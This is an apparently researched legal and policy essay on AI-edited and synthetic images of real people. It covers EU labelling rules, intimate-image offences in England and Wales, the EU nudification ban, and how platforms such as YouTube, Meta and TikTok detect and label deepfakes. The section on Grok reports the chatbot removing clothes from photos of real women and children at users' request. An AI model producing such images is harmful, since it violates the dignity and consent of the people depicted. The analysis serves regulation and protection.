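Changing 1% of an image's pixels by 18.3 levels out of 255 scores 1.83, the same as brightening the whole image by 1.83 levels. A viewer would not notice the second edit, but the first could put a weapon in someone's hand. Meding and Sorge recommend deleting the exemption for edits that do not substantially alter the data and keeping the one for edits that do not substantially alter its meaning.

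### Standard editing and changes of meaning

The EU's legislature has kept both exemptions, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 go a long way towards solving the problem. They define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes too far if it materially affects the content's meaning, style or intent. The number of altered pixels is not among the listed factors. The Commission gives many examples, including these:

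| No marking needed | Marking needed |
|---|---|
| Removing red-eye or dust spots | Replacing a face or substantially modifying it |
| Minor cropping and colour adjustment | Extreme changes in light or colour that alter the message |
| Blurring or pixelating faces | Altering someone's body shape or skin colour |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
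| Turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one | Joining pictures in a way that changes how they represent people or events |

Some edits could count as either routine or synthetic. Software that colours an old portrait has to choose a skin colour for the sitter. Deleting a background can also delete the people standing in it. If a photograph shows a mayor being arrested beside her deputy, an editor who removes the deputy as "background" changes what the photograph shows about the arrest.

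The term "face replacement" appears to cover Best Take. Google could reply that the Commission meant swaps between different people, and that opening someone's eyes in a family portrait changes nothing of substance. That argument is fair for most family portraits but not for the picture of the joke, and the phone can't distinguish between the two.

The Commission accepts that one system can make both minor and substantial edits, and only the substantial ones need marking. A company that sells editing software must therefore either build software that judges the meaning of each edit or mark everything. Marking everything is legally safer, but if nearly every phone photograph carried the mark, it would no longer help people tell a retouched holiday picture from a fabricated one.

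The duty to disclose deep fakes has no exemption for standard editing, but the Commission doesn't count minor changes as deep fakes. An advertiser can therefore normally remove a passer-by from the background of a picture without a label. A newspaper that substantially changes the background of a news photograph may need a label, because readers rely on the background as evidence of what happened.

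### Section 66E and the original photograph

Rules on intimate images go beyond labelling. In England and Wales the main one is section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Parliament added it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and it came into force on 6 February 2026. Anyone who intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of another person without consent commits an offence, unless they reasonably believe the person consents. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the creator shared the image or had a motive such as causing distress.

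A purported intimate image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, although it "is not, or is not only," one. It must also appear to be of an adult and to show the person in an intimate state. The words "not only" cover partial edits, because an altered photograph is still partly a photograph.

The age condition uses the same impression test as the law on pseudo-photographs, so the two are consistent. If a fake of a 17-year-old gives the impression of an adult, section 66E covers it.

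The section does not contain the word "real", but the image must be of "another person" who has not consented. An invented person can neither give nor refuse consent, so the section does not cover a lifelike nude of an invented adult. It does cover an image in which software undresses a real woman without her consent, even though the body shown is invented, because the image only has to appear to show her.

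Taken alone, the definition would make it an offence to brighten an authentic intimate photograph, since the result would no longer be "only" a photograph. Section 66E(4) prevents this by comparing the edited picture with the original. Someone who modifies a photograph of a person does not "create" a purported intimate image if the result still appears to show that person and does not appear to show either of these:

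- anything on the statutory list of intimate states "which is not shown in the photograph or film"
- a person who is not in the original.

A man who has an authentic intimate photograph of his former partner can crop it, brighten it or change the wallpaper without committing this offence, although sharing it without her consent would be a different offence. He loses the exemption if he edits the picture to expose a part of her body that was covered or to add another person.

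The wording is less clear about an edit that exposes more of a part that was already partly visible. The defence would argue that the original already showed the listed part, and the prosecution would argue that the extra area is new. The EU's ban avoids this ambiguity by expressly covering any edit that increases exposure.

Someone making an image probably can't avoid section 66E(4) by first changing a dress into underwear and then treating the result as the original for a further edit. This is because the starting point has to be a photograph or film of the person, and the section distinguishes photographs from images that only appear to be photographs.

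Magistrates can currently impose up to six months in prison, a fine or both. Makers can defend themselves by proving they had a reasonable excuse, and the government must publish a review of that defence within two years. Section 66F makes it a separate offence to ask another person to create such an image, even if the image is never made and wherever in the world that person is. Typing a prompt into an image generator probably counts as creation under section 66E, because section 66F covers requests to people.

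### What counts as intimate

Section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* lists the intimate states. The list covers sexual acts and anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual; exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts; and using the toilet or the personal care connected with it. "Exposed" includes parts of the body that are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered only with underwear. It also includes parts obscured by something other than clothing, such as digital alteration, if the obscured area is no larger than underwear would typically cover. A maker therefore can't avoid the offence by adding a small black bar.

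There is an important exception for anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", other than breastfeeding. This mostly excludes swimwear.

American federal law has a shorter list. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the definition of an intimate depiction from the 2022 law on civil claims. That definition includes sexual activity and uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and an adult woman's nipple, but not buttocks or underwear.

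South Korean law covers editing a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. Since 2024, prosecutors have not had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the result.

### Five edits to one photograph

Suppose a colleague takes a photograph of the dental receptionist, fully dressed at her desk, and edits it with AI without her consent. In the table, the result is realistic and recognisable as her, and he has published it if the American law in question applies only to published images.

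| Edit | England and Wales, section 66E | EU ban on AI systems | TAKE IT DOWN Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother skin | No | No | No | No |
| Swimwear instead of her clothes | Usually no | No, if intimate parts stay covered | No, if intimate parts stay covered | Possibly |
| Underwear instead of her clothes | Yes | No, if intimate parts stay covered | No, if intimate parts stay covered | Probably |
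| Transparent cloth instead of her clothes | Yes | Yes, if intimate parts are visible | Arguable | Yes |
| A clothed person standing beside her | No | No | No | No |

Smoothing a person's skin in a photograph doesn't violate any of the four laws. It probably doesn't require an AI mark in Europe either, but slimming the person's figure or changing their skin colour would.

The swimwear case depends on the exception for things ordinarily seen in public. The exception concerns the kind of thing shown, and people see bikinis on any beach in summer. This suggests it is irrelevant that people don't ordinarily see a receptionist in a bikini at her desk, though a prosecutor could argue otherwise. The exception also applies to conduct that a reasonable person would consider sexual, so a sexual pose that people would not ordinarily see in public could make the swimwear picture an offence.

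Underwear can cover exactly the same skin as a bikini, but people choose who sees them in underwear. Whether the colleague has committed an offence can therefore depend on the fabric and cut. He might argue that underwear is also ordinarily seen in public, on advertising posters. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would leave Parliament's rule on underwear with almost no effect.

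If the clothing is transparent, the result under American law depends on the word "uncovered". A defendant would argue that sheer fabric is still a cover, while a prosecutor would argue that a body part everyone can see is uncovered. This dispute doesn't arise under English law, which specifically mentions transparent clothing.

Adding someone to the office photograph takes the edit outside the exemption in section 66E(4), but that alone doesn't make it an offence, because the picture must also show an intimate state. If the colleague instead added a clothed bystander to a real nude photograph of her, he would commit an offence even though the edit exposed nothing new. The EU's ban would not cover that edit unless it changed the nature of sexual activity already in the picture.

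A faked kiss could damage the receptionist's marriage, but it would usually fall outside section 66E because people ordinarily see kissing in public. She would have to rely on data protection or likeness law.

### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Within weeks of Christmas 2025, the legal difference between swimwear and underwear mattered on a large scale. Users of the social network X could reply to someone else's photograph, tell the chatbot Grok to alter it, and have the result posted publicly. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes users prompting Grok to remove clothes from realistic pictures of women and children.

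According to Computer Weekly, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

These figures show what people mainly used the tool for that week, but not how many offences they committed. "Minimal attire" would naturally include swimwear, which English law mostly excludes, and the category doesn't show whether the person was real or had consented. The sample covers one holiday week when the trend was spreading quickly, so the share may have been lower at other times.

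In early January X began letting only paying subscribers request images in replies to Grok. About a week later it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, whether or not the user paid. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal. The restriction on editing was therefore broader than section 66E, which usually doesn't cover a picture of someone in a bikini.

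Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026, while the Information Commissioner pursued the data protection side. Ofcom first examined several duties, including the duty to keep children from seeing pornography. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* explains that it later narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content, to finish sooner. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X failed in those duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates in mid-October, and no final decision appears to have followed by early December.

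The case is about illegal content, so the definitions in sections 66D and 66E help decide how much of what Grok posted counts as illegal. If most of the pictures showed women in bikinis, X could argue that most were lawful, however the women felt about them.

### Offences for toolmakers

Section 66E punishes the person who makes an image, but millions of people can use the same tool. In December 2025, before the scandal reached its height, the British government promised to ban "nudification" tools. Parliament added the new offence, section 66I, through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026.

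Section 66I makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing", which can be a program, a file or an online service, for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused supplied it for that use. Calling an undressing app an art program would therefore be unlikely to help a seller if the app's features and advertising suggested it was for making intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with six months for making a single image. Unlike the offence for tools that make child abuse images, section 66I does not cover simply possessing the tool.

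Toolmakers have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. A hosting company that did not know it was storing such a tool commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly after finding out. Directors and managers are personally liable if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen.

Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences that depend less on exposure. One covers sharing, without consent, a picture of a person that has, or appears to have, semen on it or next to it. The person may be fully dressed, and the photograph may be an unaltered portrait. The word "appears" means the offence also covers semen added digitally. Such a picture may show no intimate state by the logic of section 66E, so Parliament had to define the harm separately.

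Another new offence covers pictures sent for temporary viewing. The recipient may not secretly make a permanent copy, and a copy "with modifications" still counts if it shows the sender in the same intimate state. Cropping or recolouring the picture, which section 66E(4) would exempt, is therefore no defence. These Schedule 13 offences had not come into force by late July 2026.

### The EU ban

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban nudification systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and the European Parliament both added a ban in March 2026. The timing suggests that the Grok scandal hastened the ban, though legislators were already worried about such apps. It has applied since 2 December 2026.

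The European Union's ban applies to AI systems, not directly to images. A company may not market a system whose purpose is to make intimate material of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also may not market a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and users can get it without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. They must be in line with the current state of the art, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

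Organisations that use an AI system breach the ban only if they use it to make such material, so accidental results don't count. The AI Act does not treat people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons as "deployers", its term for users with legal duties. The receptionist's colleague, who edits her picture at home for his own amusement, would therefore be subject to national criminal law, not the ban.

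For partial edits, the ban's list of intimate parts is longer than the American one and shorter than the English one. It includes exposed buttocks and breasts. The ban does not cover a realistic picture of someone in underwear if no intimate part is revealed. It also does not cover virtual try-on apps for clothing if they expose no intimate parts or the customer has explicitly consented.

### Do the rules cover too much?

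Ireland supported the European ban, but in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), it asked for careful drafting "to avoid any unintended consequences". Legislators seem to have taken such worries seriously. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text defines what triggers the ban in more detail than the Council's or the Parliament's earlier version. The preamble also permits companies to develop a model's general ability to generate images.

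Critics have a stronger case against the British rules. A lingerie shop's virtual fitting room makes realistic pictures of customers in underwear, so English law treats it as a tool for making purported intimate images. The shop can rely on its customers' consent, but if someone uploads a stranger's photograph, the shop has to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent that. Under the European exception for fitting rooms, the shop would not have to prove this.

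Satirists face a similar problem. Section 66E covers a lifelike picture of a government minister giving a speech in his underpants, an old kind of joke, if only his underwear covers the listed parts of his body. There is no exemption for satire, so the satirist would have to prove a reasonable excuse. Defenders of the section can reasonably reply that courts must take account of freedom of expression, and that a cartoon would make the same point without looking like a photograph. But artists would still have to find out in court what counts as an excuse. The government could reduce this uncertainty by listing satire as an example of a reasonable excuse when it reviews the defence.

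Developers who publish a model's files for anyone to download can't supervise later copies, so the EU's preamble requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a company released the system. Section 66I has no such wording, though a court could reach the same result by interpreting "reasonable steps" to mean steps the developer could take before release. The section's specific defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but not independent safety testers. Testers who use invented faces or consenting volunteers would face less legal risk, because the offence concerns images of real people and the defence concerns images made without consent.

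### Do they cover too little?

Campaigners can object that the lists leave out much of what made the Grok episode harmful. A woman who finds a bikini edit of herself under her own post may feel as humiliated as one whose edit shows underwear. A list also shows makers exactly how far they can go. The Korean test would treat both edits alike, because it depends on the sexual character of the result, not on which garment it shows.

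The Korean approach creates uncertainty because whether a picture could cause "shame" depends on who is looking, and a vague offence gives police and prosecutors wide discretion over fashion pictures, jokes and fan art. The English method of listing what counts seems better for an offence that can send someone to prison for a picture nobody else has seen. The case for an open test is stronger for civil claims and for removing posts, where a mistake does the maker much less harm. Parliament could also keep the list but narrow the gap by removing the exception for swimwear when an edit replaces ordinary clothes. That change would fit section 66E(4), which already compares the edited picture with the original.

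Clothing can also be intimate for religious reasons. If someone edits a headscarf off a Muslim woman who always wears one in public, none of the English, American or EU lists applies, since people ordinarily see women's hair. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 does cover this case, because it treats a picture as intimate if it shows a person without attire of religious or cultural significance that the person consistently wears in public. A stranger might not know what the person consistently wears, and so might not know that an edit breaks the Australian rule, but anyone who deliberately removes a headscarf from a photograph has seen the woman wearing it.

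Even a complete definition needs enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported research that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online. The tenth, which appeared to be down, was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites together received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU.

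One afternoon is too short to judge a ban, and the sites' operators may have waited to see whether anyone would act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but they do little to deter an anonymous operator outside the EU. The Commission has therefore also sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta, asking how they prevent the spread of these tools. These companies control app stores, search results and advertising, and unlike the sites' operators, they have offices and assets in Europe.

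## How platforms and AI companies define and detect real people

Most synthetic depictions never come before a court or a regulator. Social networks and companies that sell image generators decide whether to refuse, label or remove them, and each uses its own definitions. Some of these definitions cover far more than the law does. Because companies have to apply their definitions to enormous numbers of pictures, they turn them into automatic checks, which make mistakes.

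### The platforms' wording

*Drowning in AI Slop* compared the rules of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube as they stood on 8 August 2026. The table combines its findings with the companies' own pages. X's test comes from a 2024 version of its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy*.

| Platform | Realism and alteration | Public figures | Must the person shown complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Creators must disclose using AI "to meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content" | Reviewers consider whether a public figure appears in a sensitive role | Yes, to have a likeness removed, with some exceptions |
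| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Users must disclose "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered" | Same consent rule for everyone | Usually, for intimate images |
| TikTok | Users must label "AI-generated or significantly edited content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people" | Advertising rules treat public and private figures separately | Not under the advertising rules |
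| X | Media "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated, or fabricated"; users have no duty to label | No separate rule in this test | No |

YouTube has the clearest account of who counts as a real person. People can ask it to remove a realistic synthetic version of themselves if they are "uniquely identifiable", which it defines as others being able to recognise them from the video. Recognising yourself is not enough, and a first name or a fleeting image usually isn't either, but a face, a voice or a full name can be. A picture that doesn't show the dental receptionist's head but has her full name in the caption could therefore qualify, though it is a doubtful case under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

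YouTube usually requires people depicted in synthetic videos to file their own privacy complaints, and it refuses complaints from their spouses, siblings and colleagues. It makes exceptions for parents, legal representatives and close relatives of the dead, and for complaints made on behalf of vulnerable people or those without internet access. Its reviewers then consider factors including whether the video discloses that it is synthetic, whether it is parody, and whether it shows a public figure doing something such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate.

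Creators also have a separate duty to disclose, which doesn't depend on a complaint. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires them to disclose content that makes a real person appear to have been arrested, so the picture of the mayor in handcuffs would need a label if it appeared in a video. Beauty filters, sharpening and upscaling count as minor edits that don't need disclosure. That is lenient for upscaling, which can invent features in a blurred face. Creators may also clone their own voices without disclosing it, though under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a professional could have to disclose the same clone.

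TikTok has repeatedly changed how its rules distinguish public from private people. An earlier version of its *Integrity and Authenticity* guidelines banned synthetic likenesses of anyone under 18 and of private adults. It banned those of public figures only in political or commercial endorsements, or when the likeness broke another rule. It defined public figures as adults with "a significant public role", such as politicians, business leaders and celebrities. The version TikTok (2024) released in April 2024 allowed likenesses of private adults with their permission, and barred fakes of public figures being bullied, making an endorsement or receiving one.

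In September 2025 TikTok replaced that list of scenes with a ban on AI content that is misleading "about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", according to BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes*. The new wording can cover unlisted harms, but users will find it harder to predict what it prohibits. The old distinction remains in advertising, where TikTok's *Misleading and false content* bars misuse of a public figure's likeness without permission, "particularly in misleading contexts". TikTok also removes private people's likenesses used without permission once it learns of them.

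### The toolmakers' wording

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid users to use a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids them to deceive others by impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 forbids depicting "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner".

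These clauses don't define a likeness or set a different standard for public figures, and they differ on almost everything else. If a user makes a lifelike clip of a mayor dancing on a desk and labels it as AI-generated, Google's clause permits it because of the label. OpenAI's probably does too, if the label leaves nobody confused. The xAI clause doesn't apply to the dance, but it would prohibit a pornographic cartoon of her, however unrealistic, because it has no realism test. It also doesn't mention consent, so on its face it forbids a performer from making such pictures of herself. X's limits on using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothes go further than this clause.

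### Meta's rule of 2020 and the Biden clip

Meta has changed its definition under pressure. In 2019 critics attacked the company, then called Facebook, for leaving up a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. The following January it announced a new rule, according to Axios' *Facebook changing deepfake policies* (2020). Meta would remove a video only if it was made with AI and an average person would not notice the editing and would probably believe that someone in it "said words that they did not say". The rule exempted parody, satire and edits that only cut words or changed their order. It would not have covered the Pelosi video, which had been slowed down with ordinary software.

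In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip made from footage of President Joe Biden and his adult granddaughter on the day they voted in 2022. In the original footage, Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, at her direction. The clip looped that moment so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. Meta refused to remove the post, and another user's appeal led to the Oversight Board's decision in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). The Board is a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

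The Board agreed that the clip broke no rule. It was edited without AI, it changed Biden's actions rather than his words, and the loop was too obvious to mislead an average user. But the Board called the policy "incoherent" because ordinary phone software can mislead people as well as AI can, and a false action can do as much damage as a false statement. It recommended that Meta cover audio, actions and every method of editing, state which harms it wanted to prevent, and label misleading media instead of removing it when it broke no other rule.

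X's 2024 test had already avoided part of this problem by covering edits that fundamentally alter a recording's "composition, sequence, timing, or framing" and distort its meaning. Slowing the Pelosi video changed its timing and looping the Biden clip changed its sequence, so neither method of editing would have put the video outside the test. The Biden clip might still have been excluded because its editing was so obvious.

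Meta adopted much of the Board's advice. According to Loyola University Chicago, in July 2024 Meta moved manipulated media from the misinformation it removes to the material it labels. Photographers complained that the "Made with AI" label was appearing on genuine photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" the same month.

Meta's *Misinformation* standard, as of August 2026, allows the company to label digitally created or altered photorealistic images and video, and realistic-sounding audio, if they create a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something of public importance. The content doesn't have to involve AI, speech or a person, so the standard can cover a fake image of a burning city. The Biden clip would probably still go unlabeled, because few people would take the loop for ordinary footage and the post had fewer than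 30 views.

### What the Board asked for next

Since then the Oversight Board has mostly objected to how seldom Meta uses its labels. In November 2025 it held that Meta should have put a "High Risk" label on a digitally altered video that was likely to deceive the public during a significant event. The next such case, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, concerned a video that purported to show widespread destruction in Haifa. The video was posted in June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, and received more than 700,000 views. The Board found that six users had reported it and that nobody at Meta had reviewed it.

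According to the Board, a broad definition had so little effect because Meta automatically added its ordinary "AI info" label only to still images and relied on users to disclose AI video and audio. Only Meta's in-house policy staff could apply the "High Risk" labels, and only after someone had referred a post to them. The Board asked for much more frequent labelling and a separate standard on AI-generated content. Meta declined to create the separate standard in May 2026. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Board co-chair Mansour called this "a missed opportunity for structural clarity".

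In June 2026 the Oversight Board addressed a case about a private person. An Instagram user had posted an eight-second, reportedly AI-generated video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Another user reported it, saying it impersonated a friend who had already closed her account. According to the Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta replied that it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself.

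Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate images has three conditions. The image must be non-commercial and come from a private setting, it must show nudity, near nudity, sexual activity or a sexually suggestive pose, and there must be a sign that the person did not consent. That sign can be a vengeful caption, a report from police, the media or a victims' representative, or a report from the person depicted or someone with the same name. Meta conceded that the video would have broken the rule if the woman had reported it. Her report would have been evidence that she existed and had not consented.

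A related Meta rule forbids "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and applies even without a complaint. It covers a real person's head or face on a sexually explicit or suggestively posed body, real or fictional. Meta found that this rule did not apply either, partly because its narrower definition of near nudity excludes visible underwear. The Board noted that the older kind of fake puts a real face on another body, whereas AI impersonation fabricates a whole person who resembles the victim. The Board had already asked Meta in 2024 to replace "photoshop" with a more general term.

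The Board ordered the video's removal and recommended treating the context of AI-generated sexual impersonation as a sign that consent is lacking. It also wanted people to be able to name trusted friends or relatives to report on their behalf. Some members would also have accepted reports from any account holder who recognised a person without an account. Research on face recognition supports this proposal, because friends can recognise a private person much better than Meta's reviewers could. But friends can also lie, and the Board itself relied on one user's account of who the woman was.

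Meta replied in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026, updated 22 September), agreeing only to assess whether the three recommendations were feasible. It already doubted that the new consent signal was workable, saying that adults sometimes willingly share AI pictures of themselves and that it could not reliably check whether a friend was authorised to complain. The Board's answer to the first point is that mistakenly removing a post does less harm than leaving up a sexual fake. That seems right for a post that a friend has reported, but it would be a less persuasive reason to remove every AI picture of someone in underwear, since many show people who don't exist.

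### Names, faces, consent and copies

The simplest check is to block certain names. DALL·E 3, the image generator that OpenAI released in 2023, was built to decline requests for public figures by name. Such a block relies only on the words of the request to determine whether a picture will depict a real person. It doesn't take into account whether people would recognize the person, how realistic the picture is, how much it was edited or what it shows. The tests of image models showed that a little-known name often produces an invented face, while a description with no name can produce a celebrity. A block can therefore refuse a harmless picture and allow a convincing fake. A list long enough to protect private people would also contain names that thousands of others share.

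Face matching uses software, rather than a viewer, to recognize a person. To use YouTube's likeness detection, a person submits a government identity document and a short selfie video, which the company uses to make a template of their face. YouTube scans each newly uploaded video once and compares every face it detects with the enrolled templates. It says it immediately discards the data on everyone else. Enrolled people see a list of possible matches and can request removal, make a copyright claim or leave the video up. YouTube does not remove a video solely because of a match, and reviewers still consider whether it is parody.

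YouTube has quickly widened access to its likeness detection tool. It opened the tool to politicians and journalists in March 2026 (PPC Land, *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists*) and to celebrities without a channel in April (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In May it began extending access to everyone over 18 (Android Authority, *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself*, 2026).

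Likeness detection recognises only faces, and only those of people who enrol. It doesn't determine how much of a video was made by software, so YouTube warns that the matches may include authentic footage of the person. It doesn't detect cloned voices, although the company hopes to add this, and a single scan at upload will not find fakes that were already online. False matches should also increase as more people enrol. If a million people enrolled and the software wrongly matched one in a million pairs of strangers, each new face would wrongly match one enrolled person on average.

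The Oversight Board rejected face matching for Meta, citing privacy, surveillance and bias. Its concern about bystanders is valid, because the software has to scan every face in a video to find the few that are enrolled. But without face matching, victims have to search for fakes themselves, which is a serious drawback for private people, who may never learn that a video exists.

Consent by enrolment requires people to opt in before an AI tool can depict them. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, people had to record themselves before they could appear in others' videos. Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* praises this "cameo" feature because people could choose who used their likeness and withdraw permission at any time. The institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, also notes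 that gaps in enforcement appeared soon after launch.

Enrolment establishes that a video depicts a real person, and which one, because the face comes from a recording the person made for that purpose. It works well for people who enrol, but everyone else depends on the generator refusing to depict them, which relies on blocked names and face matching, with the weaknesses of both. The dead can't enrol, and Sora at first allowed videos of historical figures. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him in October 2025 at his estate's request. People who enrol and later withdraw permission also can't recall videos that others have already downloaded.

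Platforms can find copies of a known picture without judging its content. Meta supported the development of StopNCII.org, which lets adults create a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an intimate picture on their own device. Participating platforms compare uploads with the hash, and the picture never leaves the device. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for young people called Take It Down, which is separate from the Take It Down Act.

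PDQ, an open image-matching method that Meta published in 2019, reduces each picture to a 256-bit fingerprint and counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits. The usual setting treats pictures as copies if they differ in 31 or fewer, so a resized or slightly recoloured copy still matches. Heavy cropping can prevent a match, and a new fake made from the same photograph will have a different fingerprint.

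The person who submits the fingerprint has already answered the five questions about the picture, and the software only determines whether another file is nearly the same. Matching is therefore very good at stopping copies of a known picture, including fakes, without any dispute over realism. It doesn't help a victim who has no copy of the fake, and a dishonest user could submit a lawful picture of somebody else, so platforms still need to review disputed matches. Pressure to stop such images is growing in Britain. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned firms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

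### How platforms label AI content in practice

*Drowning in AI Slop*, which researchers at Maastricht and St. Gallen released in September 2026, measured how platforms' labelling works under EU law. At the end of August, the researchers searched the four platforms for 15 topics linked to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "politician", and five AI terms, such as "deepfake". Removing duplicates and unsuitable posts left 10,722. From these they randomly sampled 500 posts, 125 per platform, with 100 of each 125 from the risk searches and 25 from the AI searches.

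Three of the researchers coded the sample. They first looked for clear signs that software had generated the visual content or manipulated it beyond standard edits. They included techniques other than AI because the EU's Digital Services Act covers any technique. If a post qualified, they applied the European Commission's four criteria for a deep fake, watching the post once at normal speed and judging it as a viewer with little digital experience would. They recorded visible watermarks and other disclosures separately so that labels could not affect whether a post counted as a deep fake.

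After a trial round, pairs of coders judged the rest independently before settling their disagreements. Besides the simple rate of agreement, *Drowning in AI Slop* reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

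| Judgement | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Generated or manipulated | 83.0% | 0.68 |
| Shows a person, object, place, entity or event | 91.0% | 0.49 |
| Subject exists or plausibly could | 81.3% | 0.58 |
| Style resembles a genuine recording | 78.4% | 0.55 |
| Falsely appears authentic or truthful | 89.1% | 0.67 |
| Deepfake overall | 84.3% | 0.68 |

For the overall judgement, the formula implies that the coders would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. They got about two-thirds of the way from there to perfect agreement. They were specialists who had a written codebook and had practised together, so moderators working quickly would probably agree less often. The coders agreed least often on whether the style resembled a genuine recording, although "photorealistic" or "realistic" is the key word in the disclosure rules of Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

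The coders identified 177 posts as generated or manipulated, of which 75 were deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes found through the risk searches, only 14, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few posts, the true rate for similar material could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, even if the sample was random. Deepfakes with known view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The figures for individual platforms come from even fewer posts, so they are a poor basis for ranking the platforms.

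To test detection directly, the researchers made 17 lifelike images and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten AI tools, and uploaded them from an empty account on each platform. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. *Drowning in AI Slop* found automatic labels on 36 of the 59 uploads a day later:

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
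| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

Instagram's result includes videos, so Meta's detection had improved since the Haifa case. But platforms removed most of the original signals when they processed the files, so a downloaded copy is harder to label when someone posts it elsewhere.

These labels address how realistic a post looks and whether software made it, but do little for the person depicted. The study's criteria also exclude a clearly stylised picture of a politician, which the researchers note can still be harmful.

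### Broader rules and satire

Private rules can reasonably be broader than criminal law because mistaken removals do less harm than wrongful convictions, and because companies can act in countries whose laws offer victims little protection. Experts told the Oversight Board that in some conservative communities, even a fake, non-sexual video of a woman in public with men can lead to ostracism, forced marriage or violence. None of the statutory lists of intimate states would cover such a video.

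The Integrity Institute would go further and bar any use of a real person's likeness without consent, whether or not the person is a public figure, while leaving creators free to depict fictional people. It admits that some cases would be hard. A bigger problem is that politicians rarely agree to be mocked, so the rule would forbid most realistic political satire. Mansour takes the opposing view that being AI-generated, or even misleading, is not enough to justify restricting expression.

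It is not known how much satire platforms remove. The EU requires them to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but the researchers in Maastricht and St. Gallen could get a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media only from Instagram. Instagram removed or demoted the post in 99.97% of those cases. The figure excludes most labelling and doesn't show how many posts were satire, so it neither supports nor refutes the complaint. Platforms can also be too lenient. In July 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted Kohls's mock Harris advertisement without the note that it was parody, and X left it online.

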